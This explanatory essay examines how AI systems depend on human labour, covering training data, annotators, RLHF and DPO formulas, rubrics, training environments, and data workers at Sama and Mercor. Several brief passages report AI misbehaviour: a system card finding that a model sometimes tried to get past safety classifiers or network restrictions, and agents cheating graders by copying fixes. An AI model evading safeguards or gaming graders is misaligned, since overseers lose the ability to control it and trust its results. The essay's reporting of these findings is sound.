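# How far AI depends on human labour, and what that means for alignment

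## The human work in an AI system and three ways to depend on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots learn from material that people made. People also select that material, show a model how to answer, judge its answers, test it, and monitor it after its public release. Some of these people do research at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are data workers, whom companies pay to produce, label, rate or filter material for training and testing. Probably the largest group wrote books, forum posts and computer code for other people to read, without knowing that their work would be used to train AI.

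How far AI depends on human labour matters for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or the public intend. Human judgement is one of the main ways a model learns those intentions, so the model can also learn people's errors and partial views. Some people also hope that humans will keep control of an AI industry that needs their work. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on the sense in which the industry needs it.

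### One model from start to finish

Claude Opus 5 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Anthropic released it in July 2026 and published two documents on how it was made. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, ten trillion tokens is about as much as twenty million people would write in a year at a thousand words a day each.

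Almost none of those people were writing for an AI company. The text came from web pages that Anthropic's crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026, Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), collections that Anthropic licensed, printed texts that it acquired, and the chats of users who had allowed this. Some of the rest is synthetic data, which was generated by other models that had learned from human text. Anthropic gives no figure for the synthetic share, so outsiders can't tell how many of the ten trillion tokens people wrote directly.

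The next step is filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied the model, mentions removing duplicates and sorting text with classifiers, which are programs that assign documents to categories. Software can do much of this. But Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency, write in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026) that automatic filters miss subtle cases and that human content moderators are essential for refining the data.

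This first long phase, which developers call pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet a usable assistant. The model continues a prompt in whatever way its training documents make likely, so it may follow a question with more questions or with a popular falsehood. Because learning to predict text does not favour true or helpful continuations over merely probable ones, developers train the model further on examples and judgements of the behaviour they want.

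Annotators, the data workers who label material or judge a model's answers, do much of the paid work in this second phase. Some write demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate; Rani and Williams describe workers who craft "ideal" responses to complex prompts. Others make preference comparisons, marking which of two or more answers is best. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such comparisons to score answers and trains the model to produce answers that score well. For Opus 5, Anthropic hired crowd workers through data-work platforms and lists three jobs for them: preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour.

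Annotators are not all interchangeable. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, distinguishes people who label generic material in bulk from subject experts, such as doctors who label medical data or lawyers who label legal answers. Experts may also set the tasks, since only someone who knows a field can write a problem that is hard in the right way and say what a good solution contains. The explainer says that human labour enters at this second phase, after pretraining. That is right for paid labelling, but human labour enters much earlier if one counts the writers whose text makes pretraining possible.

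Before release, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself, partly with automated tools, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran others. The laboratory's researchers and engineers design the training and read the results, and Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for them. The company was assessing its own product against a threshold in its own safety policy, but only it has a full view of what its staff do.

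People continue to work on an AI system after its release. Anthropic describes a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, a threat-intelligence effort, and options for responding quickly when users discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). When the company monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Software can flag such events, but someone at the company still has to decide how serious they are and what to change. This is part of human oversight, which means people watching, approving, correcting or stopping a system in use. People also do more ordinary work, such as keeping data centres powered and replacing hardware that fails.

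### Building, improving, running

The phrase "AI depends on human labour" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

An AI system depends on human labour in one sense if nobody could have built it without that labour. This dependence concerns the past, so it does not change if the workers later quit. It seems fairly clear that Opus 5 depends on human writing in this sense, because without a large body of text a model has nothing to learn to predict. It is less clear whether Opus 5 depends on any particular kind of paid work. The company used annotators to rank answers, but another method might have produced a similar model.

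Whether the system would stop improving if the labour stopped is likely a matter of degree. Improvement could slow without ending, and it could slow in one area while continuing in another. The answer also depends on what counts as an improvement. A program can check whether a model solves harder equations, but assessing whether it gives better advice to a grieving person requires a judge of some kind.

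Some AI systems would quickly stop running if the people they depend on stopped working. One of Rani and Williams's examples is "autonomous" vehicles that rely on real-time remote assistance from people. If those assistants walked out, a car would get no help in a situation it could not handle. Medical software is a less clear case. Rani and Williams hold that clinicians must validate a diagnostic system's recommendations. Without clinicians, the program would still produce recommendations, but a careful hospital would have to stop acting on them.

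Now take a chatbot of the Opus 5 kind and suppose that all of its annotators leave tomorrow.

If the annotators left, the chatbot would still answer, and a user who opened it the next morning would probably notice no change. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, and a computer calculates each reply from those numbers and the user's prompt. No annotator takes part in that calculation. The judgements that annotators made last year have already shaped the parameters, and their leaving would not undo that.

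The trouble would show up in the next version, and unevenly. The company would still have its stored preference comparisons, though these cover older models' answers to older prompts. It could keep training on mathematics and programming problems where a program checks the result, ask other models to judge answers, and use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. But it would lose fresh human judgement on the matters those substitutes handle badly, as well as the crowd workers who invent new ways to make the model misbehave. Privacy International notes that developers keep retraining models on human feedback to correct poor behaviour and make them more robust, for example against jailbreaks. With fewer people on that task, known weaknesses might go unfixed for longer. The chatbot may therefore fall behind what users ask of it and what attackers try, even though it does not itself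 get worse.

The thought experiment cannot settle how far it would fall behind, which is an empirical question, but it does show that the answer depends on who leaves. If the world's writers stopped instead, the annotators could go on ranking answers, but the model's knowledge would stay close to its present cutoff, which for Opus 5 is May 2026. If the researchers left, improvement would suffer in every area, at least if Anthropic's judgement of its model is correct. If the technicians left, the chatbot would eventually stop working, however well it had been trained.

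### From labelled pictures to ghost work

Earlier AI systems depended on annotators more completely than chatbots do. A program that learns to recognise objects in photographs by supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer, and for a long time the only practical way to get those labels was to have a person look at each picture. Amazon made such people easy to hire in 2005, when it opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers to do small tasks. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a man hidden inside.

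Researchers soon used Mechanical Turk to build datasets. The best known is ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009. They gathered candidate pictures from the internet and paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm whether each one showed the intended object. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet won the yearly recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to neural networks afterwards. The network could not have learned its categories without the workers' labels, each of which was a human judgement.

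Language models reduced this dependence on annotators. The next word in a document serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate ten trillion tokens. Annotators returned at a later stage of training, to shape the behaviour of models that had already learned a great deal.

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave this kind of labour its name in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They applied the term to a wide range of piecework that companies route through the internet, including labelling, editing and content moderation. In a narrower sense, ghost work is work that a person does while the customer believes a machine is doing it. This sense describes the remote driving assistant's work better than the annotator's, because a chatbot's user correctly believes that a machine is composing the reply, but may be wrong about how many people it took to make such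 replies possible.

Lilly Irani, who studies labour at the University of California, San Diego, observed a strong belief in the technology industry that these workers are a stopgap until better AI makes them unnecessary. She argued that technology firms had reasons to like that idea, because investors prefer scalable software over a workforce that needs offices and minimum wages.

### Hidden labour or temporary scaffold

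This history has led to two opposed claims. One is that AI is mostly hidden human labour and only appears to be independent. The other is that human input is useful for building the first general systems but won't be needed after that.

Rani and Williams argue for the hidden-labour view. They call human input "the lifeline of the AI ecosystem" and use *heteromation*, a term from Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, for automated systems that rely on a large and often invisible base of human work. Their account of how companies build these systems is strong, but their account of how the systems run is weaker because it groups written answers and rankings, which people supply before a chatbot's release, with remote assistance and clinical checks, which happen during use. Readers could conclude that a chatbot needs its annotators while it runs, as a self-driving car stuck at a junction needs its remote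 assistant.

"Mostly" is also ambiguous unless the claim specifies what is being measured. Unpaid writers supplied vastly more text than paid annotators did, but the annotators' small share may have a large effect on the model's behaviour, since it helps to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the scaffold view. David Silver led work on game-playing systems at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. They argue that the human data able to improve a strong system is running out, and that human raters limit what a system can learn. Raters who judge a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down good strategies that they don't recognise as good, and a system that learns from their ratings will never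 find those strategies. Silver and Sutton propose letting systems act and learn from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a new material.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that a system can go far beyond its human starting material, but it comes from a field where software can verify every step. They admit that earlier systems of this kind, including those that mastered chess and Go, never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave language models their breadth.

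Investors have backed the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by trial-and-error learning. He was raising about a billion dollars, according to a report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. By September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). That valuation reflects what investors expect, but it is weak evidence that the method will work outside games and formal proofs.

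Even the view that human labour is a temporary scaffold for AI leaves some of that labour in place. Suppose a user asks for help with getting fit. Heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps are all measurable, but something has to determine which of them matter and how much. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's own reports of satisfaction to tune the reward and help correct misalignment, so that a little human data guides a lot of machine learning. This scheme needs less human judgement, but that judgement still sets the system's goal, which makes it the most important part to monitor for alignment.

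Both sides accept that people's writing and judgement went into today's general systems, so they disagree less about the past than their language suggests. They disagree more about how these systems will improve. Anthropic was still paying people to compare its models' answers when Opus 5 appeared, more than a year after Silver and Sutton's paper.

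## How people's judgements are turned into training

An annotator's judgement changes a model only after developers convert it into a form that a training program can calculate with. They can have the model imitate answers people wrote, train it towards the kind of answer people preferred, or score its attempts against criteria and tests people wrote beforehand. A current assistant has probably been trained in all three ways.

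### Demonstrations

Training a model to imitate people's answers, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, uses the same calculation as pretraining. The training program takes a prompt and a person's answer, computes a loss for each token of the answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person wrote "sorry" where the model gave that word a probability of 25%, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. After many adjustments, the model tends to answer new prompts in the manner of the people who wrote the demonstrations, instead of continuing the prompts as a web page might.

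Demonstrations can now cover whole pieces of office work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a report that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a firm that supplies training data, asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from their jobs. Each contractor was to pair the finished file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

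The drawback of training on demonstrations is that someone has to do the work well before the model can copy it. A demonstration also contains no information about bad answers, so the model doesn't learn which of its mistakes matter most.

### Preference comparisons

Saying which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this fact to train simulated robots and programs that play simple video games. A person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, a program that scores behaviours to predict which ones people would prefer. A working reward model can score far more behaviour than any person could watch.

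The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives close to 0% or 100%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

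To train the reward model, developers show it pairs that annotators have already judged and minimise this loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chooses B.

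After each judgement, training moves the two scores further apart if the annotator chose A and closer together if the annotator chose B. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the other choice, which is 0.27 when the annotator chooses A and 0.73 when the annotator chooses B. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The scores therefore come to reflect how divided people are, at least when the reward model is trained on enough judgements of similar answers.

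This formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 does not mean that an answer is good. Nor does a one-point lead over another answer, since both answers can be terrible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is usually the model that came out of the demonstration stage. Training tries to maximise the average, over many prompts x and answers y, of

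r(x, y) − β × ln( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

P_start and P_new are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to the answer. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. The average of this logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, or from similar ones, and its scores are reliable only for text of that kind. Without a penalty, training can lead the model to produce strange text that happens to get a high score, or to repeat a single high-scoring answer.

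The choice of β strongly affects how often the trained model gives each answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the known result that the objective is at its maximum when each answer's probability equals its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model wrote them equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model would write A 73% of the time, which matches the split among annotators. With β at 0.1, it would write A about 22,000 times as often as B, so users would almost never see the answer that 27% of annotators preferred.

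Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best probabilities to express an answer's score in terms of the model's own probabilities: r equals β × ln(P_new / P_start), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the loss above and train directly on the annotators' pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a larger adjustment when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. Developers no longer have to train a second model or run reinforcement learning, which saves a good deal of computing and engineering. However, DPO needs just as many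 comparisons, so it does not by itself reduce annotators' work. The 2023 experiments covered models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

### InstructGPT and the practice since

The best-documented early use of the whole sequence is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors also had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from.

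The demonstration stage used about 13,000 prompts and the comparison stage 33,000. Another 31,000 went into reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. Annotators saved time in the comparison stage by ranking four to nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts would have yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

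Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The contractors who judged the results had also produced the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced none of it. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A modest amount of human work on behaviour was therefore worth more to users than a hundredfold increase in the size of a model that had received no such work, although this doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more.

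Since 2022, developers have shifted much of their reinforcement learning to problems where a program checks the answer, and have given some of the judging to other models. They also hire more lawyers, doctors and engineers, and give annotators real conversations instead of single prompts. But people still compare answers, as crowd workers did for Opus 5.

OpenAI runs a task of this kind, called Project Lily, which the technology news site 404 Media revealed from leaked documents. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. The reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details beforehand, but it acknowledged to Cox that some get through.

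International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays more of the report, outlines the work. A reviewer gets a conversation and a summary of the user's earlier dealings with ChatGPT. The reviewer writes down what the user was trying to achieve, then critiques several versions of the chatbot's reply and rates each from one to seven. The aims include less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that ChatGPT is allowed to say it found some information but not to claim experiences, such as being a chef. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but otherwise do not grade the facts.

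OpenAI can use ratings like these to train a reward model in the way described above, because a reply rated six and a reply rated three make a preference pair. It may well use them in other ways too. One contractor, who earns more than $50 an hour, said that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. Because reviewers apply the company's rules, a six given before a change may not mean the same as a six given after it, and a reward model trained on both will learn a mixture of the two rules.

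### Rubrics

A preference comparison records which answer an expert preferred but not why, and it covers only the two answers the expert saw. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer, is meant to address both limits. The expert writes down in advance what a good answer contains.

For *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and more than 19,000 criteria. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. An essential point gets +8 or more, and an error that makes the answer harmful or invalid gets −8 or less. Each criterion must cover one thing, be either true or false of an answer, and contain all the information a grader needs. For example, "states that the gain is taxable in the year of sale" would qualify, but "discusses the tax issues well" would not. A second expert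 reviewed each task, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Doctors have done similar work for HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries took part.

PRBench and HealthBench are tests, but the same kind of list of criteria can also be used for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest formula. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

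For example, a tenant might write that their landlord has kept the deposit for three months, and a lawyer might write four criteria for the reply. The weights below are the ones Gunjal and colleagues assign to essential, important and optional points and to pitfalls.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the landlord has missed the legal deadline | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
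| Advises a written demand before going to court | 0.7 (important) | no | yes |
| Mentions the small-claims court | 0.3 (optional) | yes | yes |
| Cites no law that does not exist | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | no |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer B invents a law and still gets nearly the same reward as answer A. Many lawyers would find that absurd. They could instead use weights like those in PRBench, say +10, +6 and +2 for the three useful points and −10 for an invented law, and divide by 18, the most an answer can earn. Answer A would then get 12/18, or 0.67, and answer B 8/18, or 0.44. The facts about the two answers are the same in both versions, so the weights are a separate judgement that someone has to make.

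Training then compares several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers for each prompt. A common algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less probable.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, this calculation gives zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. That happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, the probability that all eight get the same result is 0.1^8 + 0.9^8, or about 43%. A rubric gives partial credit, so a near miss usually scores higher than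 a hopeless attempt.

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, also used a small amount of expert time to train a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search program finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria and checked a judge model's scores against experts' grades. The judge then scored rewrites throughout training, on a set of 79,000 questions with eight rewrites for each. It produced more than 6,000 scores for every expert grade.

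Combined with an automatic measure of search quality, the rubric improved retrieval modestly, by up to about 6% over pass-or-fail rewards. The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, although the paper's case for rubrics is based on fields such as finance where no answer key exists. The result is decent evidence that partial credit helps training, but weaker evidence that a hundred expert grades are enough for a hard professional field.

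Gunjal and colleagues tested doctors' rubrics more directly. They trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers, 23.9% when trained on a judge model's plain mark out of ten, and 34.8% when trained with the doctors' rubrics. Rubrics that another model wrote from a reference answer did about as well, at 35.9%, but those written without one reached only 32.0%. So the doctors did not have to write the criteria themselves, but it helped to base the criteria on a good answer. The test was also marked with doctors' rubrics, which probably favours any model trained on rubrics.

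All this depends on the judge model applying the criteria correctly. In PRBench, the better judge models agreed with experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other. This suggests that those models can mark each criterion reliably, but it doesn't show whether the criteria together measure quality.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt rubric scores. Practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, sometimes by scoring it against a rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two pieces. The researchers had used different prompts to produce work at three levels of quality, so they knew which order to expect. Within each task, the ranking from the choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the expected order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from rubric scores. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where the choices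 were right 67% of the time and the rubric scores 54%. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

Perhaps experienced lawyers notice things in a brief that nobody thought to put on the list. The study measured grading, not training, and tested one set of rubrics against a kind of quality that the researchers made themselves, so I would not conclude much from it about rubrics in general.

 

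Developers still have practical reasons to use rubrics. Once an expert has written a rubric, a judge model can apply it to millions of new answers without the expert's help, and developers can trace a low score to a particular criterion. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics for mathematics that mark down faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

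### Training environments

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs or clicking through websites, practise in training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. The environment determines what actions the agent can take and what effects they have. Each task has an instruction and a grader. In the Excel copy, for instance, the instruction might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the agent's table with a reference solution.

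Engineers first build a copy of a website. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that each copy costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. People who know the job then write the tasks, which takes knowledge of the field more than skill in machine learning. They decide what counts as finished work and express that as a unit test, a reference solution or a rubric.

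Next they test whether the model can learn from the task. If the model always fails or always succeeds, it learns nothing, for the reason Bansal and colleagues give. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, another person may try the task without seeing the solution, to check that the task can be done.

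The builders also look for ways an agent could cheat. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code and copy the fix from it. The grader would give full marks, and training would reinforce the copying. Barber and Denain's sources named cheating as their main worry about quality, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for it.

Once the grader is sound, the agent can practise without human supervision, and its successful attempts can serve as demonstrations for later models. The training still relies on the human judgement built into the grader, and it doesn't account for anything the grader leaves out. As one researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain, many different programs will pass the same unit tests, and some are much better designed than others.

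Developers may also drop a task for harder ones once a model succeeds at it about 70% of the time, so they constantly need new tasks as models improve. The people Barber and Denain consulted found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering the quality. They said the difficulty of managing experts and checking their work limited production, while finding experts was easier.

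## Who does the data work, what it costs and how it is protected

A lawyer who writes a rubric and a school-leaver who draws boxes around cars are both data workers, but they work in nearly separate labour markets. AFP, reporting an investigation by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, describes most labellers as aged 18 to 30, living in low-wage countries and earning little for their level of education. At Sama, a labelling company in Nairobi, the lowest full-time salary in 2025 came to roughly $1.20 an hour. Developers' growing demand for experts has created a second, better-paid tier. One contractor on OpenAI's Project Lily earns more than $50 an hour.

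The low-paid tier of data work is based in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for reasons that have little to do with AI. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, cites high youth unemployment, few other jobs and weak regulation there.

### Sama

Sama began as Samasource, which hired young people from poor neighbourhoods to do digital work for foreign clients at formal wages. Its backers expected workers to learn skills, leave for better jobs within about two years and make room for others. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, admits to having believed this too. The Rockefeller Foundation gave about $1.6 million to Samasource's Kenyan work between 2009 and 2015.

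Facebook, now Meta, became Sama's most important client. It first contracted Sama in 2017, when Sama hired about 1,500 people to label data (Criddle and Murgia, 2023, *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*). Within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating posts, and its moderators had to look at beheadings and child abuse.

To train a filter, OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. TIME reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover benefits, supervisors and buildings. In early 2022, Sama dropped the OpenAI work. Vota, citing TIME, writes that most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid tasks and that others lost their jobs.

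Defenders of such jobs compare them with what else a young person in Nairobi could get, and the evidence for their case is unusually good. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day training course. They randomly assigned 281 to a control group, 286 to the course, and 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama. About two and a half years later, the referral group was earning 37% more than the control group, and its unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. The course alone brought no significant gain, which suggests that the job made the difference.

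Sama's pay at the time averaged $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. People in the referral group also reported being more satisfied with their lives. However, the trial covered labelling, not moderation, and Sama was hiring quickly for a large client during part of it.

Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores employers, examined whether Sama's pay supports a household. Sama's lowest Kenyan salary was then 30,805 shillings, or about $238 a month. (The hourly figure above assumes 22 nine-hour shifts a month, the schedule that Atkin and colleagues describe.) Sama said it had used a standard method for calculating a living wage, but its calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants. Independent estimates that include this cost are higher than Sama's salary. This probably explains how Sama could say in Citizen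 Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* that its teams receive "living wages and full benefits", while workers told Fairwork that they lived hand to mouth and borrowed to get by.

Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent workers. Sama had refused Fairwork access to its Kenyan and Ugandan sites and to a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found people through unions, worker groups and a public call. Unhappy workers are more likely to answer such a call, so I would not use the interviews to estimate how many of Sama's staff felt watched or bullied. The findings on contracts are firmer because Fairwork also examined documents from management. Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people with several years' service, and paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ran out. Workers could then spend weeks "benched", waiting without pay for a new contract that might not come.

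Sama had also been in court for years. It dismissed a moderator, Daniel Motaung, in 2019 after he led an attempt to form a union, though Sama says he had bullied and coerced colleagues. It stopped doing moderation work in early 2023 and cut about 200 jobs. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) mentions a 2024 lawsuit that alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 former moderators. More than 100 were still seeking redress in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

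Shopifreaks reports that Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026, after allegations that workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it filmed in bathrooms. Meta then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce, as counted by Fairwork the year before.

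In November Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company blamed litigation, but losing its largest programme seven months earlier must have hurt it too.

Vota points out a gap in the evidence that data work leads to better jobs. People who had left Sama by the end of the randomised trial were still earning more than the control group, but they had left one at a time, while the company was hiring. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same city in the same month.

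### Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruiting tool, now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and people with doctorates to produce training data and judge models' answers. The Information first reported its finances in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) relays them in detail in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In the first half of 2026 Mercor took in $614 million, about 91% of it from model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the six months. That fits the 33% gross margin 茄子 gives for the second quarter.

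One of the relayed figures looks wrong. 茄子 writes that revenue grew 70% year on year and that it exceeded the total for all of 2025. If both were true, Mercor would have earned about $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second, a steep fall for a company that was growing fast. The 70% may be a comparison with the second half of 2025, but the $614 million figure does not depend on it.

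Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, payments to them would fall from about 67% of revenue to 54% and then 44%. This need not mean lower hourly pay. In July Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds training environments, and an environment can keep bringing in revenue after the experts who helped build it have finished their work.

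Investors seem to believe the forecast. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Foody also writes that "more than five million experts" in the network get paid to train AI. Divided equally among five million people, $410 million is $82 each for half a year, though a small minority probably earns most of the money.

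Mercor depends on a few buyers, as Sama did. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Scale AI, an older supplier, began to lose OpenAI's business after Meta invested in it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Professionals who work for Mercor have more to fall back on than Sama's workers did, because a doctor who loses a contract there can still work as a doctor.

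### Freelancers in Europe and the United States

Some workers share features of both tiers. Scale AI's Outlier platform pays freelancers to compare chatbot answers, write prompts and solve mathematics or programming problems. Many of them are as educated as workers in the expert tier, but their work is as insecure as that of the other tier.

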